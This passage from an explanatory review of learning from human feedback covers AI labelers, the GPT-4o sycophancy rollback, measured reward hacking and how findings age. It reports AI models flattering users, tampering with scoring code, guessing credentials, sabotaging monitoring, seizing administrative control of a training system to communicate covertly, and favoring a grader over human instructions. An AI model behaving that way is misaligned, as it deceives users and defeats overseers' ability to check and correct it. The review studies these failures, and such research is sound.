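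Some of the models' errors were systematic. The researchers and the models received the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, so on those it mostly chose the proposal that the researchers had rated lower. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points. Like the labelers of 2019, the models seem to have relied on a feature that is easy to check instead of one that is hard to judge.

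Commenters on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and could not search the web. The researchers could also talk to one another, while each model judged alone. More time or debate might raise both scores. The labels are also only opinions, since nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which led to useful research.

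Models do much better at research when its results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

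Those agents could train a model, see how it scored on the benchmarks and try again, whereas a judge in *TASTE* had to predict quality from a description. The difference matters for AI feedback because a developer who can check AI labels against a measured outcome can correct the labeler. Labels for research proposals can only be checked against human judgments, and people agree with each other too little for that check to be reliable. A policy trained on such labels would learn to write proposals that appeal to the judge, and developers would have no reliable way to notice if the proposals got worse.

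### Bias, cost and mixed labels

The usual objection to AI labelers is that they pass on their biases. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy may adopt and amplify a labeler's biases, and they recommend trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment. The reply is that people are also biased and cost far more. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices, less than a tenth of the cost of a human label.

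The lower price of AI labels can compensate only for random errors. Even if 30% of AI labels were random flips of perfect human ones, six times as many would make up for the errors and, at a tenth of the price each, would still be cheaper. Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that they all share. Human labelers also share some biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, but they differ in many other ways, and those differences partly cancel out. This happens much less with labels from a single model.

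Pooling human and AI labels has not worked well, although a mixture might combine the low price of AI labels with the independence of human ones. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for the Reddit summaries. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues had more success in 2025 by dividing the work, with people checking a small set of labels that the models then built on.

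*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 2026 work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including proofs that such a method can recover people's preferences. For example, if an AI labeler picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people pick it in 55%, human labels on 1,000 of the same pairs are enough to measure the 15-point bias to within a few points. The developer can then correct for it in the remaining pairs. This works only if someone suspects a length bias and the human labels are consistent enough to correct toward. For chatbot answers, a few thousand labels may be enough. For research proposals, on which experts working alone agreed 53% of the time, a small human sample would mostly measure noise.

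## What frontier systems in use show

Developers can combine human comparisons with AI labels, rubrics and automatic tests. The public learns how they use this mix in frontier models, and how it fails, from developers' reports, outside evaluations and problems that users notice.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trained the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals that measured, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it. OpenAI said the weights on these signals shape the resulting model, but did not publish the weights.

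In the early experiments, paid judges compared outputs under instructions. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up rates a single answer, has no instructions about what to reward, and chooses whether to rate it at all. Findings about trained labelers may not apply to such ratings, which the early experiments did not test.

In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training in one sentence, which says only that the aim is an assistant that follows the values in the company's written constitution. The card's review of training data adds that the model practiced agentic coding, mathematics and operating a computer through its screen, along with tasks meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. A grader could be a language model or a fixed program. But the card doesn't say whether Anthropic uses its crowd workers' choices to train a reward model, to check an AI grader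 or only to help compare finished models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training summary in Anthropic's November card and earlier ones.

Reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, sometimes disclose more about a single stage of training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a plot from the technical report on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. The plot shows the model's score on a coding benchmark during training, with and without a filter that blocked some forms of cheating. Outsiders can see from it how one reward behaved, but that reward came from automatic tests rather than human comparisons.

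Even a full count of labels would not show how much human comparisons matter. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 of them and uses them to tune an AI judge, which then labels 10 million pairs. People supplied only 0.1% of the labels, but they influenced how the judge chose all the others. If the developer had instead added the 10,000 comparisons to the training data without using them to tune the judge, removing them might hardly change the model. Telling these cases apart would take training runs with and without the human comparisons. The public record therefore supports only the conclusion that human judgments still play some part in training frontier models.

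### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained one failure of human feedback in unusual detail. In the year after it launched GPT-4o, it made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each combining many small changes that developers had first tested separately. The April 25, 2025 update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data.

One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Although each change had looked beneficial by itself, OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

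The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's usual pre-launch checks did not stop its release. Automatic evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

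Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will tend to score well on a test that counts them. Eisenstein and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a simulated judge trained on the reward models' own comparisons.

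The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when its metrics were good.

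### Too much optimization, or the wrong signal?

In the 2020 summarization experiment, labelers disliked the heavily optimized summaries, so new comparisons would have exposed the reward model's error. In the GPT-4o episode, real users seemed to like the model in the test. The problem was at least partly that users' approval of an answer differs from its value to them. More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected this and might have made it worse.

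In its first explanation, OpenAI also pointed to the signal. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum. A user who likes one flattering answer may still object after a month of them, which short-term feedback would not capture.

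Changing the weights on reward signals can cause this failure without making any signal less accurate. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.92 to 0.64. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.68. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

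The evidence fits a badly weighted signal better than the overoptimization seen in the 2020 result, but both may have contributed. To check, OpenAI could have asked careful judges to rate copies of the model saved throughout training. If quality had first risen and then fallen, the episode would resemble the 2020 result, and stopping earlier would have helped. If flattery had made the model worse from the first steps, the signal or its weight would be the more likely cause. OpenAI's account includes no such measurements.

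In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT developed what Rogero calls a seeming obsession with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced it to a reward model for a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that did not, so models trained against it learned to mention them. They were exploiting an irrelevant preference in a learned reward model, as policies did in the early experiments.

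OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of the affected outputs, so the quirk persisted beyond the training run that had produced it. The 2020 experiment did not cover this kind of spread. A KL penalty can't remove such a quirk, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that already has it.

### When the reward is a test

A model can exploit an automatic test by doing only what the test checks, or by tampering with the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how often OpenAI's o3 did this when METR, an independent evaluator, tested it on software and AI research tasks. Sometimes o3 changed the scoring code or found a stored answer instead of solving the problem.

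An early version of o3 hacked its scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two sets of tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on the other, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggested that o3 hacked more often on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, but RE-Bench may also have been harder, and it used different software to connect the model to the tasks.

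These rates probably understate how often the models hacked. On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the tasks where they had found hacking. On HCAST, where scores could not exceed 1, another model flagged suspicious runs for staff to review. When METR compared the two ways of flagging runs on an older Claude model, they found five cases of hacking in total, but only two were found by both methods.

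METR also added different instructions to one task and ran o3 on it 20 times with each. The table, which Rogero reproduces from METR, gives the share of runs in which o3's first response included a plan to hack.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

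With only 20 runs per instruction, the differences may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behavior. METR warned that the medical setting may have looked contrived to o3, so the model might act differently in a more convincing one.

Misunderstanding what people wanted doesn't explain all of these hacks. After o3 planned one hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it said no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that such plans were acceptable. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

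METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so they could only reveal habits from its training. METR noted that its tasks probably resemble the environments that train models to get high scores more than those that teach them to follow instructions and respect users' wishes. Human feedback may therefore have worked in the conversations it covered without changing how the model behaved in coding tasks.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training supports this explanation. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. Training with human feedback then removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This limits the claim that comparisons teach a model what people want, because what the model learns may not carry over to kinds of work the comparisons left out.

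It worked better to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. A model that hacks under this instruction isn't disobeying, so training doesn't reward disobedience. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work found gaps in it. Anthropic's team recommended it only as one safeguard among several.

Anthropic found a related problem while training Mythos 5.1. A small share of the computer-use tasks began with a login screen but did not supply the right credentials, and the reward favored attempts to get past the screen. When Anthropic tested for this behavior in environments without the flaw, Mythos 5.1 and the company's other models tried to guess credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

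### What carries over from the early account

In all these cases, as in 2020, a fair measure of quality became less reliable when training rewarded the model for scoring well on it. The thumbs signal, the Nerdy reward model and the coding tests have little else in common, so this early finding doesn't depend on human labels or a particular algorithm.

The smooth curve in KL divergence does not apply as readily to frontier systems. Gao and colleagues plotted scores averaged over many prompts, and the proxy's errors built up gradually. A coding test often gives full credit or none, so a hack gets no reward until it works. The rate of hacking also depends heavily on the task. METR found hacking in 0.7% of runs across one set of tasks and in every run on a single task in another set. The same model produced both results, so distance from the starting model can't explain the difference.

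A short calculation shows how little movement a hack may require. Suppose a starting model cheats in one attempt out of a thousand, and training raises this to 80% without changing how it writes either honest or dishonest solutions. The KL divergence is then

0.8 × log(0.8/0.001) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.999) ≈ 5 nats

If the starting model had cheated only once in a million attempts, a shift of about 10.6 nats could make it cheat most of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' main policies moved 14 to 18 nats from their starting model and wrote better summaries. A limit that was safe for their summaries could therefore allow a coding model to cheat most of the time.

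METR suggested using a monitor to find hacks and then repairing the scoring code, much as fresh labels repaired the reward model in the Atari experiments. Penalizing the model each time the monitor catches a hack is riskier, because hacks that the monitor misses still earn a reward. METR cited experiments in which strong training pressure of this kind taught models to get around the monitor. The Atari experiments avoided this problem because their simulated judge never missed an exploit.

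Repairs may also not last. In 2026, OpenAI models in training misused an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrative control of it. Rogero reports that OpenAI discovered this in early July, after a crash, then revoked the access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

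### Christiano's warning and the newer models

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, returned to the subject in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said training rewards AI for high scores and does not teach it to genuinely help people. Field paraphrases them as saying that RLHF is a temporary fix and that models are learning to game the grading.

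Christiano made a much bolder forecast, putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen in a later interview on the subject.

The claim about training is easier to test than the forecast. In one sense it has been true since 2017, when the policy was already trained to earn a high score from a reward model. The important question now is whether models pursue the score when it conflicts with what people ask. In a 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Rogero describes, researchers fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what its users, its developers and its grader preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, the model strongly favored the grader, and this tendency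 grew as training progressed.

Anthropic also found that models often reason about how their work will be graded. Early in Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model did this in most of its longer coding attempts, even when the prompt did not mention a grader. In tasks meant to train alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic believes most of this reasoning did not lead to cheating.

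Developers can cite falling rates of reward hacking as evidence against Christiano's account. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the older Opus 4.6 on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

| Tasks | Instruction | Opus 4.6 hacked | Mythos Preview hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Do not hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
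| Computer use | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Do not hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row and responded better to instructions. On the computer-use tasks, telling it not to hack cut the rate by about 70%, whereas Opus 4.6 hacked slightly more often with that instruction. Some of these differences could be noise. The coding figures are consistent with as few as 40 runs each, which would make the gap in the first row only three runs. The trend seems to have continued, since Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

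Results from other evaluators are mixed. Rogero found benchmarks on which more capable models hacked more and one on which they hacked less. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a public benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. These figures don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, because an evaluator that counts looking up an answer as cheating will report a higher rate than one that counts only tampering with a test. But they do show that a decline in one company's figures isn't enough to establish a decline across frontier models.

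Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Christiano warned about this in Toronto, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavior audit. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. The audit figure therefore makes low hacking rates less certain, but it doesn't show how far to correct them.

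A low rate of reward hacking can also have different causes. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. A model that leaves a test alone because it expects a grader to catch any tampering would count as honest in the developer's statistics, but it might cheat where it expected no check. Lower rates benefit users in either case, but they support trust in unmonitored work only if the model would behave the same way there.

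Christiano's view is also compatible with falling hacking rates. Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano after the lectures and reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doubts that this will be enough for systems far more capable than people, and he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping them under control. Today's hacking rates can't settle that disagreement, because they include only the hacks that people and their monitors can still recognize.

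## How such findings age and how to label them

A hacking rate that Anthropic measured in April 2026 remains true of the model it tested, but most readers want to know about the model that came out in September. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) illustrates the problem with a test score. If GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024, that will always be true, but the next release may make a paper's conclusion that language models score 68% false.

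Iacono uses "model age" for the time since the tested model's release and "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and products have changed. Claims about models of the same age can differ in currency. A ranking of models may be wrong within weeks, while a finding about how much students trust a chatbot may hold for years.

### What changes underneath a finding

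A finding about learning from human judgments depends on the model being trained, the judge, the optimizer, the task and the baseline. Changing any one of them can change the result, as these examples from the earlier experiments show.

| What changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Model being trained | After training with feedback, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters beat an older Pythia model more than four times its size. |
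| Judge | The 2019 labelers preferred copied opening sentences to Reddit users' own summaries, while the better-supervised labelers of 2020 rated such copying poorly. |
| Optimizer | With a similar number of labels, a different learning algorithm raised the score on Enduro from 0 to about 1,600 and lowered the score on BeamRider from about 10,000 to 3,000. |
| Task | Policies that moved 14 to 18 nats wrote better summaries, but a shift of about 5 nats could be enough to make a coding model cheat most of the time. |
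| Baseline | A model far ahead of the reference summaries in news datasets only tied with paid freelance writers. |

A new generation of models usually changes several of these at once. Developers also change their graders, tasks and training methods between releases, so when a newer model gives a different result, researchers can rarely tell which change was responsible.

Other findings fail because they were never right. When Fluri and colleagues reran the study of models that mislead people, they found that part of the original result came from code that cut off the stories. That part needed correcting in 2024 as much as it does in 2026. A finding has aged only if it was right under its original conditions and those conditions no longer apply.

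Old results sometimes hold for new models. In the *TASTE* test of research judgment, some of the best models on general benchmarks still scored near chance.

### How fast evidence goes out of date

The most direct measurements of how findings age come from studies of medical systematic reviews, which combine the results of all suitable trials on a question. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), by Kaveh Shojania and colleagues, followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures. A review counted as needing an update when new evidence changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed something important to doctors, such as a new harm.

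The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% needed an update within two years and 7% were already out of date when published. Reviews whose original trials disagreed went out of date at about twice the rate of the others. By analogy, the early claim that reward models gain more from parameters than from data was unlikely to last, since two OpenAI studies had already reached opposite results by 2021.

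Research on AI has mostly measured the age of the models in published papers, which is easier than measuring how findings age. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release, up from 69% in 2023. The 2023 papers came mostly from existing reviews and the 2026 papers from new searches, so part of the trend may come from how Gabashvili found the papers.

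Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Among journal articles with usable submission dates, the newest model tested was already a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took another 137 days. For preprints, which appear without peer review, the median age was 218 days. Even if journals published articles on the day they were submitted, the results would often be about superseded models.

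In medicine, the average lag reached about six quarters by mid-2026, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Researchers do move to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up. If they had kept to the mix of model families they studied in 2023, the lag would have reached nearly 11 quarters. Randomized controlled trials, the most rigorous study design, were the furthest behind, at 2.8 model generations, while preprints were 1.7 generations behind.

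Days since release are a rough measure, because some successors are much better than others. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.5 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

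That figure depends partly on estimated test dates, because only 18% of the papers available in full text said when testing took place. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.5 points. Another problem is that, by Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

None of these studies shows how often a newer model would have changed the result. Gringras and Salahshoor say so themselves, and Gabashvili notes that a successor does not make the earlier findings invalid. The 5.5 years in medicine is how long conclusions lasted, so it is not comparable to the 474 days in AI, which is how old models were when papers about them appeared.

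### Results that do not carry over

Researchers working on the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, have tested more directly whether findings survive a change of setting. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why developers had adopted few of the many improvements proposed for the design. They rebuilt many of these improvements in a single codebase, starting from a model with 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and, in most cases, held either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly constant.

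Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped tended to be small changes, need more parameters or time, or come from the codebase the team was using. A fault in the rebuilt versions could have produced this result, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. The fixed settings may still have hurt modifications that need their own tuning.

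The original papers were at most a few years old, so this is better evidence that the findings were narrow than that they aged. An improvement that works only in its inventor's code will seem outdated as soon as somebody else tries it. Huang and colleagues had to recover many implementation details for the Reddit summarizer, which suggests that preference learning is just as prone to this problem.

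Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisited the same question for 19 newer modifications in 1.2-billion-parameter models. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only two modifications produced gains clearly larger than the variation between random seeds. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

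The nine modifications that completed training at 3 billion parameters all still helped or hurt as they had at the smaller size. But the order of the helpful ones changed, and the correlation between the two rankings was slightly negative, at −0.27. The broad conclusion of 2021 thus held for new methods on models five times as large, while a ranking of individual methods did not hold after a 2.5-fold increase in size. In the reruns of the Reddit experiment, feedback likewise helped every model, but the size of the gain varied a good deal.

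The choice of measure also mattered. One modification raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered its average score on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points. In a study that measured only prediction error, the modification would have looked almost harmless.

### Time as a condition on a result

The political scientist Kevin Munger makes a more general argument for why evidence ages. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), he uses "temporal validity" to mean whether a past result applies to a future setting. Researchers often apply results from one place to another by adjusting for known differences. If a training program helps young workers most, and a second town has more young workers, they can estimate a larger effect there. This works only if the first town had at least some people of every kind found in the second.

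That requirement fails over time because new conditions arise. Munger's example is the Arab Spring. Censorship had given governments a favorable media environment, but it stopped working once enough people had phones with cameras and internet access. No amount of earlier data could have shown the effect of these phones, because nobody had them when it was collected.

In nearly all of the early preference experiments, a judge could review a whole clip, summary or answer within minutes and understand it about as well as the policy did. More experiments like these would give a more precise estimate for the same situation, but they could not show what happens when a policy understands its work better than the judge does.

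Munger thinks there is no way to avoid arguing that the new setting resembles the old one in the ways that matter. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a later version of the argument, suggests that Munger's conclusions may be too pessimistic about research in practice. It says the argument applies to analysts who are unwilling to make strong assumptions.

There is good reason to expect overoptimization in new systems, given the fairly mild assumption that training for high scores on a flawed measure tends to exploit the flaws, whatever the model's size. This doesn't show how large the effect will be, which researchers usually try to estimate by extending a trend.

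### A test of extrapolation

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, examines what such trends can support. The paper models the effort B needed to correct a fault as a power of the model's size N:

B = aN^α

A model 100 times as large takes 10 times the effort to correct if the exponent α is 0.5, and 100 times the effort if α is 1. When α is below 1, a developer whose budget grows in proportion to model size spends a shrinking share of it on corrections.

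Canale used two-choice questions to measure three faults in Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The targets were 55% for sycophancy, measured as agreement with a view stated in the prompt (50% was the reference level), 10% for false answers, and 5% for risky answers, such as those that favored seeking power. Each model trained on corrective examples until it met the target at two consecutive checks. Canale then converted the number of examples into computing effort.

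| Fault | Rate before correction | Exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fell with size, from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 37% to 48%, with little change by size | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | Rose with size, from 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

The exponents differ, which is a reason to avoid any general claim that alignment gets easier or harder with model size. Sycophancy also shows that a fault can become much more common in larger models even when the effort needed to correct it doesn't clearly grow faster than model size.

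The exponents are sensitive to individual runs. In the planned experiment, the exponent for sycophancy was 0.89, partly because it was hard to get the only run at 72 billion parameters to its target. The apparent jump in difficulty disappeared when Canale added two more runs, which reached the target as easily as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had.

The result for false answers depends on the choice of target. Larger models started closer to the 10% target, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (for the original target without the second check) to 0.57. A replication on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters again gave exponents below 1 for false answers and risky dispositions, though the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

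For both of those faults, the exponent also rose when Canale left out the smaller models. For risky dispositions, it rose from 0.48 across all sizes to 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Canale proves that the exponent rises this way when the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. In that case, a trend fitted to small models understates the growth at larger sizes.

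Suppose correcting one fault takes 90√N units of effort and correcting another takes 10N, where N is model size and the smallest model has size 1. A researcher can test only sizes 1 and 100, so they fit a power law to those results and extend it to size 10,000.

| Model size N | First fault, 90√N | Second fault, 10N | True total | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
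| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 109,000 | 36,100 |

The fitted exponent is about 0.64, but at size 10,000 the total effort is growing with an exponent of 0.96 and is three times what the fit predicts. This was hard to foresee from the small models because the second fault accounted for only a tenth of the effort at size 1, compared with over 90% at size 10,000.

The proof covers only sums of this form. If one of the faults levels off or disappears in larger models, the same kind of fit can overestimate the harm. Reward-model accuracy has to flatten at some size, so extending the trend from small models is too optimistic. A researcher needs some idea of the curve's shape beyond the data to know which way an extrapolation is likely to be wrong.

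Canale makes no claim about frontier models. Its experiments used two-choice questions and one correction method per fault, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Many recent open models activate only some of their parameters at once, which makes their size ambiguous. Kimi K3 is 39 times as large as the largest Qwen2.5 model by total parameters but only 1.4 times as large by active ones. With an exponent of 0.83, correcting its sycophancy would take about 21 times the effort by total parameters and 1.4 times by active ones, and the formula doesn't show which count is right.

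### Existing ways to mark the limits of evidence

Medical researchers have several ways of keeping evidence current. One is the living review, to which they keep adding studies after publication. This can take a great deal of work. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes an update to a review of animal research on nerve pain, where a search three years after the original found 11,000 new publications to screen. It takes less work to check first for signs that a review needs an update. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* reports on a program that checked 24 reviews in this way between June 2011 and November 2012 and gave each a priority for updating.

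AI researchers have focused on recording what they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that includes the model version and whether reasoning mode was on. Only 21% of the full texts of papers on reasoning models reported that setting. System cards are also tied to particular models, so each has an implied expiry. Anthropic's September 2026 card had a successor by November.

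Iacono comes closest to giving evidence a stated expiry. The paper proposes a short statement listing the test dates, the exact models, the type of claim, any important successors, and the date or event that should prompt a review. Iacono completed one for the paper itself, with a review due when the sample grows, when new evidence affects the framework, or on July 17, 2027, whichever comes first. Such statements would fill a gap, since only seven of the 40 papers and reports that Iacono audited identified a model precisely, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor.

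Proofs state the conditions under which they hold. For example, the theorem by Kwa and colleagues on KL penalties will stay true, but it isn't relevant to a system whose rewards have a fixed maximum. Experimental findings also depend on conditions, but readers usually have to work them out from the methods section.

### A short label

The label below combines these practices for findings about preference learning. The combination is this reference's own, and nobody has tested whether it helps readers. The label has six fields: the claim, the conditions tested, the judge, the largest and latest models, the kind of support, and the event that should trigger a retest. The judge has a separate field because many early results depended on who compared the outputs and under what instructions.

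Here is the label for overoptimization.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Past some point, more optimization against a fixed, learned reward model lowers true quality while the model's score keeps rising. The location of that point varies with the reward model. |
| Conditions tested | Summaries and single answers to instructions; best-of-N and PPO. Quality also fell with DPO, which has no separate reward model. |
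| Judge | People in the 2020 experiment; mostly larger reward models or GPT-4 in later ones. |
| Largest and latest models | Largest policy in the tests with simulated judges: about 7 billion parameters. A 2025 test of repeated training rounds used a policy with 410 million. |
| Kind of support | Controlled experiments by several teams, an accidental repeat during a rerun, and theory. Failures in deployed systems are consistent with the claim but had no controls. |
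| Retest when | Developers replace the single learned score with a judge that reasons or follows a rubric; the policy becomes better at the task than its judge; or the work becomes too long for a judge to check in full. |

The claim field contains no figures in nats. Any such figure should have its own label, with much narrower conditions.

Under this label, the claim is already due for a retest on frontier models, given their rubric-based judges and long agentic tasks. It may still be true, but the controlled experiments did not cover agents graded by a rubric, so a reader who applies the claim to such an agent is relying on the theory and on uncontrolled cases.

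A suitable retest would train a policy against a frozen rubric judge, then have experts compare checkpoints from the run with the starting model. If later checkpoints did worse while their rubric scores rose, the claim would extend to rubric judges. If quality only leveled off, the claim should stay limited to the older reward models.

### Expiry dates or expiry conditions

The simplest way to set an expiry for a finding is by date, since anyone can see when the date has passed. But updates made on a schedule often change nothing. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* notes that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, had a policy of updating its reviews every two years, and that only 3% to 9% of updates changed the results and conclusions.

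*Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found a similar rate among reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. Of the reviews updated by mid-2017, 204 included a combined analysis of their main outcome. In 111 of those, the update added no new trials to that analysis. Only eight updates changed the conclusion.

A condition avoids much of this waste because it ties the retest to something that could affect the result. If the condition were the release of a newer model, nearly every finding would be due for a retest on the day it was published, judging by Gabashvili's 97%, and readers would soon ignore the warning. A condition based on the mechanism behind the finding works better. Overoptimization, for example, depends on a gap between the score and true quality, so a new kind of judge is a better reason to retest it than a new model release.

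The main weakness of conditions is that somebody has to notice when they are met. In the medical surveillance program, nobody checked the reviews until 11 to 62 months after their last searches. For frontier models, outsiders may be unable to check whether the conditions are met, because developers disclose so little about training.

It is probably best to review each label on a set date but rerun the experiment only if the relevant conditions have changed. For the overoptimization label, a researcher could check once a year whether developers had changed their judges or tasks. The yearly interval is arbitrary, but an unnecessary check would take only a day.

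### Cost and false precision

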